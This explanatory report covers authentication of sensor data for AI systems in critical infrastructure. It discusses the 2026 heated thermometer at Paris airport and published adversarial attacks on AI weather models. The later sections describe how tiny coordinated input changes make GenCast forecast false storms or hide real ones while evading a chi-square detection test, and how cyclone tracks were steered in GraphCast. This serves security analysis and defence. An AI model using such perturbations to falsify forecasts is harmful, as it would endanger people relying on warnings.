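# Provenance and Authentication of Observational Data for Critical-Infrastructure AI

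## Observations, AI models and what authentication can prove

Observational data are measurements of the physical world, such as the temperature at a weather station, the voltage at a substation or the X-rays that reach a scanner's detector. The provenance of a measurement is where it came from and what people and machines have done to it since. Authentication means checking that origin. Both matter more now that AI models forecast the weather, help operators run power grids, read medical scans and analyse military imagery, because these models compute their output from numbers they cannot check against the world. Cryptography, the mathematics of codes and secret keys, lets a receiver check who sent a measurement and whether it changed on the way, but not whether it was correct to begin with.

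### From the sensor to the model

A raw observation is a measurement as the instrument produced it, before anyone corrects it, fits it to a grid or merges it with other data. An automatic weather station, for example, usually measures air temperature with a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. *Subprogramme AM*, a field manual from the Finnish Environment Institute (SYKE), describes the common type, which has a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C. At 18.2 °C, its resistance is about 107.1 ohms. A data-acquisition unit reads the wire, and software converts the resistance to degrees. The conversion can happen at the station. It can also happen at the network's central processor, according to *measurements at automatic weather stations*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) guide to instruments.

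Meteorologists grade data by how far this processing has gone. GLAMOD's *processing_level*, a code table for a database of historical observations, puts electrical signals at Level 0, instrument readings in physical units at Level I, ordinary weather variables at Level II and consistent gridded fields at Level III. According to the table, countries exchange data at Level II or Level III. A forecasting centre abroad therefore receives a station thermometer's reading as 18.2 °C, without the 107.1 ohms it was converted from, and has to trust the conversion.

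The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services across Europe, receives around 800 million observations a day. Its automatic quality control rejects implausible readings and readings that disagree with their neighbours. After these checks, about 60 million observations are available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. In the next step, data assimilation, the centre takes a short-range forecast as a first guess at the current weather and adjusts it towards the observations, within the limits of physical laws. The result, called the analysis, is a complete gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, and the forecast starts from it.

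Most AI weather models still start there too, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS, has run operationally since February 2025 on analyses produced by the centre's physics-based system. In a 2026 technical memorandum, Niels Bormann and colleagues at ECMWF tested how much the AIFS depends on the observations behind those analyses. They withheld whole classes of observation, one at a time, and reran both systems' forecasts for two three-month periods. Both systems got worse, the AIFS usually by more. In the lower atmosphere over the tropics, its error could grow by twice the percentage seen in the physics model, although its forecasts remained better overall. The experiment removed data rather than falsifying them, so it doesn't show how much damage a forger could do, but it does make it hard to argue that AI forecasting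 has reduced the dependence on instruments.

A newer group of models skips the conventional analysis. *Huracan* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, uses only observations as input and is comparable in accuracy to ECMWF's ensemble forecast. ObsCast, the regional system in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), uses no physics-based model in training or in operation. These designs are cheaper to run, and they open forecasting to organisations that could never afford a conventional system. However, conventional systems compare every reading with a physics-based first guess and treat readings far from it as suspect. End-to-end models lack this check unless their builders add one.

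Other sectors have similar chains. In energy, instruments at a substation measure voltage and current, and software uses the measurements to estimate the state of the grid. In health, a scanner's detector records X-rays, a computer reconstructs an image and a diagnostic model analyses it. In defence, a sensor on a satellite or drone records light or radar echoes, and a model searches the processed picture for vehicles or ships.

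### Five places where someone can falsify an observation

1. The surroundings of the sensor. Someone warms the air next to the thermometer, as with the heated sensor at Paris airport in 2026. The instrument works correctly and measures the wrong thing.
2. The device. Someone with physical or remote access alters the calibration, replaces the software or swaps the instrument, and the station reports 22.2 °C while its wire is at 18.2 °C.
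3. The transmission link. Someone changes the message, or sends an invented one, between the station and the receiver. The Finnish instrument maker Vaisala, in Vaisala's *Radiosonde message authentication*, concedes that messages from weather balloons have historically had no security mechanism at all.
4. The exchange or processing centre. An intruder or an insider edits data after they arrive. One account here may reach thousands of stations, and since staff and software change data at this point every day for good reasons, a bad change is harder to pick out.
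5. The archive used for training. AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. A false entry in an archive like this does nothing to today's input, but it can alter what the next model learns.

Quality control happens mainly at the centre and is designed to catch broken instruments. It will reject a sudden thermometer reading of 60 °C, but a forger who knows the checks can keep false data within their limits. The published attack on the GenCast weather model therefore relies on small alterations to satellite data.

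### Integrity, authenticity and accuracy

Data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority since a given moment. They have authenticity if they come from the source they name. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes authenticity as "the property that data originated from its purported source". Data are accurate if they are close to the true value of the thing measured.

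A thermometer that has drifted by two degrees can send inaccurate data that still have integrity and authenticity. A forged reading can be accurate if the forger happens to guess the right temperature. In practice, authenticity implies integrity, because an altered message no longer comes wholly from the source it names, but data can have integrity without authenticity, as when a file supplied by an impostor has stayed unchanged since.

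Official texts use these words loosely. NIST's entry for *integrity* lists more than twenty definitions, and several count authenticity as part of integrity. The US intelligence community's definition measures integrity by how far people can trust the data, given their pedigree and lineage. A rule that demands "data integrity" may therefore require a simple file check or a full account of origin, depending on which definition its drafters intended. Here integrity has the narrow meaning.

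### The tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file or message of any length. Public procedures such as SHA-256 compute it without a key, so anyone can run them, and changing one digit of the message gives an entirely different hash. Simpler checksums detect errors caused by noise on a line. The CRC-32 checksum common in local networks misses only about one in four billion random error bursts longer than 32 bits. But NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) warns that particular changes to a message alter the checksum predictably, which a skilled attacker can use to get an altered message through.

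A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key, which the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. Vaisala's proposal for weather balloons uses a 32-byte tag, which can be shortened to 8 bytes where radio capacity is scarce. A MAC protects the two parties against outsiders, but it cannot settle a dispute between them because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. For the same reason, each additional receiver who gets the key is another possible forger.

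A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The owner signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them. This suits data handled by many parties. Signatures are longer (64 bytes in the scheme Vaisala considered) and require more computation.

A public-key infrastructure provides assurance that a given public key belongs to a given station. In the arrangement NIST describes, a registration authority confirms the applicant's identity, and a certification authority then issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the name to the key. A receiver checks the certificate before the data. The infrastructure also has to withdraw certificates when keys leak. Its reliability depends on how well people check identities and guard the certification authority's own key.

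Attestation is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, from the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes the device that produces the evidence, the verifier that compares it with known good values, and the party that relies on the verdict. The device builds up the evidence as it starts. Code in read-only memory, which an attacker cannot easily change, records what the start-up program looks like before running it, and that program does the same for the operating system. For a weather station, the relying party would be the network operator or the forecasting centre.

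A provenance record accompanies the data and shows where they came from and what happened to them, including the station, the thermometer, and any conversions or corrections. An audit trail stays with the computer system and lists, in chronological order, who created, changed or read what. An intruder can edit either one unless something protects it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them.

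### A reading of 18.2 °C becomes 22.2 °C

Suppose a station sends the message "Station 12, 14:00 UTC, 18.2 °C" and someone on the link wants the forecasting centre to receive 22.2 °C instead.

Suppose first that the station attaches a SHA-256 hash. The forger changes the temperature, computes the hash of the new message, and sends both. The centre recomputes the hash, finds that it matches, and accepts 22.2 °C. The forger did not have to break SHA-256. Finding two messages with the same hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> computations by NIST's estimate, which is beyond anyone's reach, but the forger replaced the old hash along with the old reading. A hash does help when the receiver gets it by a route the forger cannot tamper with. If the station operator publishes each day's hashes on a separate protected channel, the centre can detect the substitution as soon as it checks them.

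A MAC stops the forger because the tag for 18.2 °C does not match the message with 22.2 °C, and computing a matching tag requires the key. A guessed 8-byte tag has a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of being correct, or roughly 1 in 18 billion billion. A signature also stops the forger, since only the station holds the private key. The forger could sign the false message with another key and produce a mathematically valid signature, but the certificate for that key would not name Station 12.

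Two gaps still remain on the link. First, the centre can tell that a message is bad but can't recover the true value of 18.2 °C, so a forger who can corrupt messages can still make a station disappear from the record. Second, if yesterday's genuine message is sent again today, its tag is still valid. The receiver catches this only if the protected part of the message includes the time or a running number and someone checks it.

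A forger can also leave the link alone and warm the thermometer instead. The resistance of the wire rises to about 108.6 ohms. The station converts this correctly to 22.2 °C, computes a valid MAC or signature and sends the message, which arrives unaltered. The certificate is valid, attestation correctly confirms that the station runs its proper software, and the audit trail correctly shows no intrusion. All the cryptographic evidence is accurate, but the temperature is four degrees too high. Safeguards other than cryptography might expose the error, such as a second thermometer a few metres away, the neighbouring stations, the first guess of the forecast model, a fence or a camera. The NSA and its partners similarly warn that signed metadata on a media file is not enough by itself to determine whether the content is true.

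The remaining places lie between these two extremes. Attestation can reveal replaced software in a device but not a thermometer that someone has miscalibrated by hand. A station's signature covers an exact string of characters, so it no longer matches once the processing centre makes a legitimate correction. The NSA guidance therefore advises signing the original and having whoever makes a revision sign the revised version. That can work for a list of corrected temperatures, but not in the same way for an analysis, which blends millions of readings into one field. The centre can sign the analysis and keep the signed inputs, but an investigator would have to rerun the assimilation to connect the two. In a training archive, signatures and hashes made on arrival will reveal later tampering, but not readings that were already false when they arrived.

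### Judging a scheme

The same few questions, such as which of the five places the scheme protects, apply to a signed electricity meter and a signed satellite image. Most schemes protect the link, and vendors do not always make clear that the other four places remain unprotected.

How long authentication takes to deploy depends on whose equipment must change. Updating software at a dozen centres takes months, whereas thousands of instruments in the field may stay in service for decades. The instrument's owner usually pays for the change, while the benefit goes largely to whoever runs the model.

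In Vaisala's proposal, the ground station creates a new MAC key before each balloon flight and discards it afterwards, so no outside authority is needed to manage keys. A signature scheme would let third parties check the data too, but every balloon would carry a private key, within reach of anyone who picked up the balloon after it landed.

Authentication may add a burden per device, per message or per year. Eight extra bytes are trivial on a fibre line but noticeable on a narrow radio channel. The burden per message will also grow, because NIST expects future quantum computers to break the signature methods in common use, and a signature under its replacement standard, ML-DSA, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 in Vaisala's comparison. A certification authority costs money to run every year, even if nobody attempts a forgery.

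NIST's recommendation applies to US federal agencies that protect certain unclassified information, and others may follow it voluntarily. The NSA's guidance is advisory, and the IETF published its attestation architecture as an informational document, not a standard.

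## The heated temperature sensor at Paris airport, 2026

Météo-France, the French national weather service, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on its readings, and until April 2026 the online prediction market Polymarket used them to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On two evenings that month, the station's temperature reading jumped by several degrees and some very unlikely bets paid out. Météo-France suspects tampering. If someone did warm the sensor, as most commentators assume, the attack targeted the sensor's surroundings, where cryptography offers the least protection.

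### The jumps and the bets

The sensor's reading rose unexpectedly by 4 °C on 6 April and by 5 °C on 15 April, each time setting the day's maximum, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. It then rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, and humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

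The drop in humidity fits real warming of the air around the instruments, whatever caused it. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding water cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter, for instance from 60% to 44%. A fault in the thermometer alone would not normally affect a separate humidity sensor, and editing only the temperature figure would not have changed the humidity reading.

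Polymarket's contracts depended on the day's maximum at this one station, so a few warm minutes could decide them. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in total, and each day's volume was more than double the usual for Paris. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on 15 April an account called "xX25Xx" bet $119 against 18 °C being the day's maximum and made a profit of $21,398. The price implied about a 1 in 180 chance of winning. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the stake was 20 times the account's typical bet, and the user later deleted the account. For 6 April, DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that won nearly $14,000 from a $735 bet on 21 °C and made another $2,200 betting against 18 °C. This is suspicious,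 but no public evidence places any of the bettors at the airport.

### The complaint and the hairdryer

Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim write in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, alerted Météo-France to both jumps. Traders questioned the results on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, also reported the readings. After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the gendarmerie brigade at the airport. It told DL News that it based the complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but did not describe those findings.

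The popular explanation is that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer. NPR traces this theory, and another involving a lighter, to traders and weather watchers in online forums. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the claim to the agency, but the agency's quoted statement names no device. Hallali thinks a portable heat source could have altered the readings, which makes the hairdryer theory plausible but still unproved. Newswav quotes Météo-France as declining further comment while the investigation continues.

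Reports also disagree about the date, the winnings and the temperature. Insurance Journal, NPR, DL News and Kennedy and colleagues all put the second jump on 15 April. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, puts it on 19 April, probably confusing it with the day Polymarket stopped using the station. Mealha also credits one user with almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, more than the €25,000 in the headline. Travel Extra gives $34,000, or €29,069, as the winnings for both days together, so Mealha may have assigned the total to one day. Kennedy and colleagues give the 6 April reading as 22 °C, but DL News reports that the winning bet was on 21 °C.

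The complaint names the offence of altering the operation of an automated data processing system, a computer crime that does not clearly cover heating a sensor with a hairdryer. If someone only warmed the air, the station's computer worked as designed, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the thermometer is part of the system and that heating it alters how the system works. No arrest, charge or official finding appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

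Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. It did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losing bets, according to Mealha. The new contracts still depend on a single thermometer. If Polymarket used the median reading from three stations instead, a cheat would have to heat the sensors at two of them.

In February, before either jump, the French gambling regulator, the ANJ, described prediction market platforms as illegal gambling services in France (*Prediction market platforms*, 2026). It noted that the main platforms had blocked French users at its request, although a virtual private network gets round the block. In July the ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). Polymarket has since filed a petition against the decision (Dawson, 2026, *Polymarket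 challenges French gambling regulator's blocking action*).

### Why a signature would not have helped

As with the warmed thermometer at Station 12, a signature on the 21.9 °C reading would have been valid, because the instrument reported the temperature it measured. A signature might even have left the losing bettors worse off, since the winners could have used it to prove that the official figure came from the official instrument. Prediction markets call the feed that settles a contract an oracle, and Mealha points out that Polymarket has no internal way to check whether its oracle is right.

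Gamblers have also attacked weather data after it left the sensor. Around 1950, according to Aeon, American gamblers tampered with government weather reports on their way to newspaper offices. A digital signature would have been more useful there than against a heated sensor, because a newspaper with the weather service's public key could have detected the tampering at once. The gamblers also tried to bribe weather officials to falsify temperatures. A signature is weak protection against bribery, since a bribed official may hold the signing key.

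The motive of winning weather bets is old. By the early 1950s, Missouri had a law against "weather-ticket" lotteries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 16 April 2026, the day after the second jump, Carrier Management (2026) reported that critics feared weather betting would lead people to sabotage weather stations.

### Checks that can catch a heated thermometer

The simplest check, which rejects values outside a fixed range, would have missed both jumps. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026) for Roissy gives an average daily maximum of 15.8 °C for April, but the April record is 28.6 °C, so 22 °C is warm but quite possible.

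A limit on the rate of change works better. The rise on 15 April averaged about 4 °C in ten minutes, so an alarm set at 3 °C in ten minutes would have caught it. But the limit is hard to set, because a cold front can lower the temperature by several degrees within minutes. A strict limit would reject some of the readings forecasters most want, while a loose one would miss a slower artificial rise.

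Comparing neighbouring stations avoids much of this problem, because real weather rarely affects only one station. The station at Le Bourget is about 9 km from the one at Roissy. According to Infoclimat, it is at an elevation of 49 metres, compared with 108 metres at Roissy. Air usually cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so Le Bourget should be roughly 0.4 °C warmer on an average day. In the example below, the two Roissy readings in the "heated" case are the real ones from 15 April, and all the other figures are invented.

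| Station | First reading | 12 minutes later, Roissy heated | 12 minutes later, all four raised by 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roissy | 16.9 °C | 21.9 °C | 17.2 °C |
| Le Bourget | 17.3 °C | 17.1 °C | 17.6 °C |
| Station C | 16.7 °C | 16.5 °C | 17.0 °C |
| Station D | 17.0 °C | 16.8 °C | 17.3 °C |
| Roissy minus the median of the others | −0.1 °C | +5.1 °C | −0.1 °C |

Heating one thermometer raises the gap between Roissy and its neighbours from almost nothing to 5.1 °C, which would exceed any plausible threshold. In the real data, Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the jump, and Hallali told DL News that it was absent from every neighbouring observation.

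If someone raises all four readings by half a degree, the gap does not change. Each station appears to have warmed by 0.3 °C in 12 minutes, which is unremarkable. Forecasting centres could still detect the change by comparing the readings with the short-range forecast they use as a first guess. If this forecast is typically wrong by 1 °C and a thermometer by 0.5 °C, the two will ordinarily differ by about 1.1 °C (the square root of 1² + 0.5²). A false jump of 5 °C stands out because it is about four and a half times the usual difference, but a false rise of half a degree is less than half the usual difference.

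Averaging over many stations helps only partly. It cancels the thermometers' random errors, but a forecast that is too cold over Paris is usually too cold over the whole region, so a small rise in the readings at every station looks like a correction the forecast needed.

Comparisons between stations also take time. National services and forecasting centres can set aside a bad reading later, but Hallali notes that controllers use the airport's data for takeoffs, landings and the choice of runway. A second sensor on the same site is the useful check for them. Two thermometers in one housing protect against a broken wire, but a heat source would warm both, so the second has to be some distance away. The thermometer is probably a small part of the expense, since a second installation also needs its own housing, cabling and regular calibration.

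Fences and cameras address the intruder rather than the temperature reading. Mealha says the sensor sits near the airport perimeter, and one Polymarket trader quoted by NPR joked that it was publicly accessible. A fence far enough away not to disturb the wind and temperature at the station would at least slow an intruder down. A camera prevents less, but it can show an operator who was there and what they were holding, which a comparison of temperatures cannot. Footage of the station on 15 April might have shown that same evening whether someone had used a hairdryer.

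### From a crooked bet to national security

In *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article published in MIT Technology Review on 17 July 2026, Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch, Franz Kuglitsch and Andrea Toreti argue that the Paris incident is the mildest version of a growing problem. Dramsch works on ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, and Monique Kuglitsch chairs a United Nations initiative on AI and natural hazards.

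The article ranks the risks by who does the tampering and why. A lone speculator manipulates one station for money, as someone apparently did in Paris. A group of traders might bias forecasts of wind and solar output to move wholesale electricity prices, at their counterparties' expense. At the top of the ranking, a state or a saboteur could falsify readings to trigger a disaster warning or suppress a needed one.

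Only the lowest of these risks is supported by an actual case. The group accepts that people or existing statistical methods can usually catch tampering at a single station, and the more serious scenarios depend on coordinated changes at many stations. Analysts do at least discuss military interest in the idea. Probasco (2026) argues in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilian users too.

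The group thinks AI makes tampering more dangerous, partly because end-to-end models lack the filtering that data assimilation provides. Researchers are also connecting weather data to AI agents that make decisions during storms, which leaves people less time to notice an odd reading. The article is right that people caught the Paris tampering, but it attributes the speculation that a hairdryer or lighter was used to the authorities, whereas NPR found it among forum users.

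Its first proposal is to monitor the stations by combining site security, automatic anomaly detection and human oversight. The group also wants faster homogenisation, the process of correcting weather records for changes in instruments or sites, to find problems in real time. This proposal comes closest to what would have helped in Paris. Its limit, which the article describes, is that careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule.

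The group also proposes defences throughout the AI pipeline, including tools that explain which inputs drove a forecast and tests of how a model responds to deliberately altered data. The explanatory tools could expose a forecast that relies heavily on one station with strange readings, but they would also show an attacker which observations sway a forecast most. ECMWF's *Ethical ML* treats this as a trade-off between transparency and security.

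The remaining proposal is a chain of shared responsibility from station operators through national weather services to forecasting centres, with each passing on any anomaly it finds. Paris shows why the chain may need to be longer. Infoclimat reported the first jump to Météo-France, yet nine days later Polymarket still settled its bets on the same thermometer. The chain described in the article does not include betting sites or the insurers who pay Hallali's company to watch the station.

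The article does not mention digital signatures, estimate the cost of its proposals or identify who would pay for them. At Roissy, Météo-France or the airport would presumably pay for a fence, a camera or a second thermometer, but the betting that gave someone a reason to heat the sensor took place on an overseas exchange that neither of them controls.

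## Altered satellite data and the GenCast weather model

Google's AI weather model GenCast forecasts the whole globe in 12-hour steps and outperforms ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) showed that tiny, coordinated changes to GenCast's input can make it predict storms that will not occur and miss ones that will. Because these changes are spread across the globe, comparing neighbouring readings would reveal little, whereas heating the Paris thermometer required a large change at one instrument.

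### The attacker and the method

The researchers assume an adversary who controls one polar-orbiting weather satellite's data. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that forecasting centres assimilate, and a polar-orbiting one passes over every point on Earth about twice a day. The adversary could be an insider, a hacker of the satellite or its ground station, someone who interferes with the transmission, or the state that runs the satellite. In each case, the adversary knows GenCast's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and wants to cause a particular false forecast for a particular region.

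GenCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart. Each contains more than 5 million numbers, such as temperatures, winds and humidities at 65,160 grid points. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate how a small rise in each number would change the forecast for a place such as London. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to train the model. An attacker nudges every number in whichever direction moves the forecast toward the desired result, recalculates, and repeats this 50 times.

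An attack can look like noise and still strongly affect the forecast because its changes are coordinated, whereas random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the forecast responds in proportion to the changes, a coordinated pattern over 5 million numbers has about 2,200 times (the square root of 5 million) the effect of typical random noise.

GenCast makes each step of its forecast by starting from random noise and refining it 40 times. Tracing the calculation back through all 40 refinements takes too much computing, so Imgrund and colleagues replaced them with two. In their comparison, two older methods, designed for image generators and robots, could not fabricate extreme wind or rain within the limit the researchers had set. They did all this on one server with four NVIDIA A40 graphics cards, so a serious attacker would not be limited by computing power.

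### What "less than 0.1%" measures

According to the paper's method section, the attack may change every number at every grid point, but the size of the changes is limited. For each variable, the changes must average zero, and their standard deviation must stay below a small fraction of the standard deviation of the background error, the forecasters' name for the error in the first guess. In the abstract, the researchers express this limit as a change to "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", which most readers would take to mean that at least 999 in every 1,000 measurements stay the same.

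If the first guess is typically wrong by 1 °C, then at 0.1% the typical change is 0.001 °C. The study's charts label the same scale "increase in noise", which could also mean a 0.1% rise in the total noise. Because independent errors add as squares, that would allow changes of about 0.045 °C. On either reading, the 0.1% describes the size of the changes, not the number of them.

About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's system, so the researchers reason that an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. They set the attacker's ceiling well below that, at 0.25%.

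### False storms, and real ones that vanish

The main experiment used 100 places drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Suez, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. For each place, the researchers picked a random date in 2022 and altered the data from two days earlier. An attack counted as successful if the forecast departed from normal by more than a threshold that would be exceeded in only about one year in 100 at an average place.

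| Forecast | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average error at the 0.25% ceiling | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

GenCast forecast an average wind of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) over 12 hours. Category 1 hurricanes usually reach such speeds only at their peak. Places near the equator were slightly easier to attack, but attacks could raise the forecast wind to high speeds everywhere.

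The researchers then tried to hide three real disasters, using altered data from two and a half days before each one peaked. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which flooded parts of Bangladesh and India in 2020, the rain fell over the sea and the target region stayed dry. The forecast track of Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer led to New Orleans. The European heat wave of 2006 disappeared even outside the region the attack targeted, but the forecast put summer temperatures around the North Sea at 5 to 10 °C, which any forecaster would have questioned.

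In the real atmosphere, a change of a few thousandths of a degree almost certainly does not grow to 24.6 °C within two days. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also builds on GenCast, looks for changes that real weather could produce and distinguishes them from attacks that exploit artefacts of the model.

For the detection rates in the table, Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the defender knows exactly how much error the data normally contain, which no forecasting centre does. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the total error was larger than it should be. The test caught the older attack methods in more than 95% of cases, apart from one method's temperature attacks, which it caught 46% of the time. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a workable defence. However, their test adds up the size of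 the errors and ignores their pattern, which is what makes the attack work. They accept that a check for physical inconsistencies might do better, but they didn't try one.

### Would it work on a real forecasting system?

Two of the study's assumptions are fairly realistic. The first is that the attacker has the model's weights. Google has published GenCast's, and most other leading AI weather models are public too. Without the weights, an attacker would have to learn from the model's forecasts. The researchers calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days on a model that makes one forecast every 12 hours. The second assumption is that the changes to the data are small, which is reasonable because a weather centre's quality control already tolerates much larger errors.

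The study's attack alters the finished analysis, after data assimilation, but a real attacker with one satellite would control only some of the observations that go into it. This is the weak point in the claim that one satellite is enough. Suppose the satellite has a weight of 1% in the analysis at some grid point. To move the analysis there by 0.001 °C, the attacker must falsify the satellite's reading by 0.1 °C, which is within the ordinary error of many instruments. To move it by 0.045 °C, the larger change that the 0.1% figure could mean, the attacker must falsify the reading by 4.5 °C, which quality control would probably reject. So the claim depends on which meaning of the 0.1% figure is right.

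Assimilation also spreads each observation over neighbouring grid points, which would blur a finely tuned pattern. The attack needs the right changes in wind and pressure too, but satellites mostly measure radiation, from which the system infers temperature and humidity. Imgrund and colleagues say they kept the limit on the noise conservative for this reason. That is a reasonable argument about the size of the changes, but it doesn't show that an attacker could produce the required pattern through the assimilation system.

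The attacker has to prepare the changes before the analysis exists, and the researchers propose using an earlier forecast to do this. The centre issues a new forecast 12 hours after the false one, and the false storm disappears if the data are clean again. To keep New Orleans unprepared for Katrina, an attacker would have to falsify data repeatedly until the hurricane arrived. The researchers did not test this, but they suggest that a longer attack might even be easier, because each analysis carries traces of earlier ones and the changes could be smaller. A speculator might need only one false wind forecast lasting 12 hours to move electricity prices.

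### The reply written for ECMWF

*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (2026) is the most direct response. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, who work for the technology company Eviden, wrote the white paper for ECMWF under an EU programme. Two ECMWF staff reviewed it, but it is not an official ECMWF position.

The researchers consider such attacks theoretical so far. Nobody has observed one against an operational system, and an attacker would need expertise, persistence and usually a breach of the satellite, the transmission or a data centre. But they write that a state could conceivably manipulate its own weather satellites, and they worry that even the possibility of an attack could make the public lose trust in forecasters. They also note that the EU AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, and recommend voluntary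 codes of conduct.

The white paper is less convincing when it compares AI models with physics-based ones. Mahendran and colleagues argue that the cost and time of finding harmful changes make the same attack unfeasible against a physics-based system. But they also describe tangent linear and adjoint models, which forecasters have long used in data assimilation to compute how small changes in a physics model's input affect its output. An attacker could use them too. The better argument for physics-based models is that they are less likely to react so strongly to a change of a thousandth of a degree.

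They are also sceptical about poisoning the training data, because ERA5 is so well documented that they expect alterations to be easy to detect.

### Attacks on other weather models

GenCast is a diffusion model, and Imgrund and colleagues' method depends on this design. Other groups have attacked other types of models, with mixed results.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model. They pushed its 24-hour forecast towards the weather of four days later, first by altering all 20 input variables and then by altering only the temperature near the ground. When they changed the temperature only over South America, the forecast there changed but didn't match their target, possibly because the model mixes information between regions and dilutes a local change.

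Arif and colleagues call their changes imperceptible because they are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. They measure the global temperature-only attack at 0.565 times the size of the noise and the South American attack at 0.105 times. These ratios compare total size, but the noise covers all 20 variables around the globe, while the attacks are concentrated in a small part of that data. The temperature-only attack is about two and a half times as large as the noise at the values it alters (0.565 × √20). The South American attack alters about one in 346 of the model's inputs and is about twice as large as the noise there (0.105 × √346). These changes are much easier to notice than those in the GenCast study.

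Successful attacks tend to leave traces in the data. *FABLE* (2025), by Deng, Galib and colleagues, tests existing attack methods on daily rainfall data for 1,320 grid points in North America. One method produced false rain in Iowa but left visible traces elsewhere in the input and disturbed the natural similarity between neighbouring points. The paper's own method preserves this similarity better by putting more of the change into the fine detail of the data. The paper fairly criticises the GenCast attack for working only on diffusion models, but wrongly describes it as limited to particular regions of the input. The GenCast attack alters data across the whole globe.

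Tropical cyclones are the most alarming target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) altered a forecast of Hurricane Maria from Google's GraphCast model so that the storm headed towards a region full of oil refineries, which might appeal to someone who profits from disruption in the energy market. The method mainly alters the model's output before a separate program extracts the storm's track. It then uses the altered forecast as a guide to find changes to the model's input. The forecasting centre can defend well against changes to the output by signing the forecast file with ordinary cryptography.

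Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, also steered predicted cyclone tracks, in a finer-grid version of GraphCast. They found that the altered forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, pressure-level height and wind, and looked more blurred than usual. A meteorologist who studied the whole map might notice this, but most people see only the line showing the storm's path.

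### Models that read observations directly

ECMWF is developing GraphDOP, a model that learns from observations alone and forecasts future observations. *DAWP* (2025) lists three drawbacks of the usual dependence on past analyses: the archives arrive late, use only some of the available observations and rely on a physics-based system. GraphDOP avoids all three but also lacks the safeguards that come with assimilation.

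A model that forecasts directly from observations removes the biggest obstacle for an attacker in the GenCast study. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the attacker could directly calculate how each satellite reading affects the forecast, instead of guessing how a false reading passes through assimilation. The studies above all altered gridded fields, so none of them tested this. An experiment that falsified one real satellite's readings in a direct-observation model would answer the question much better than another attack on gridded data.

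The same property helps the defender. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) measures how much each type of observation contributes to the model's forecast error. A centre could use these results to decide which satellites to protect and monitor most closely. Mahendran and colleagues expect explanations of such models to be easier to tie to particular instruments, because the inputs are the instruments' own measurements.

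### How well satellite data are protected

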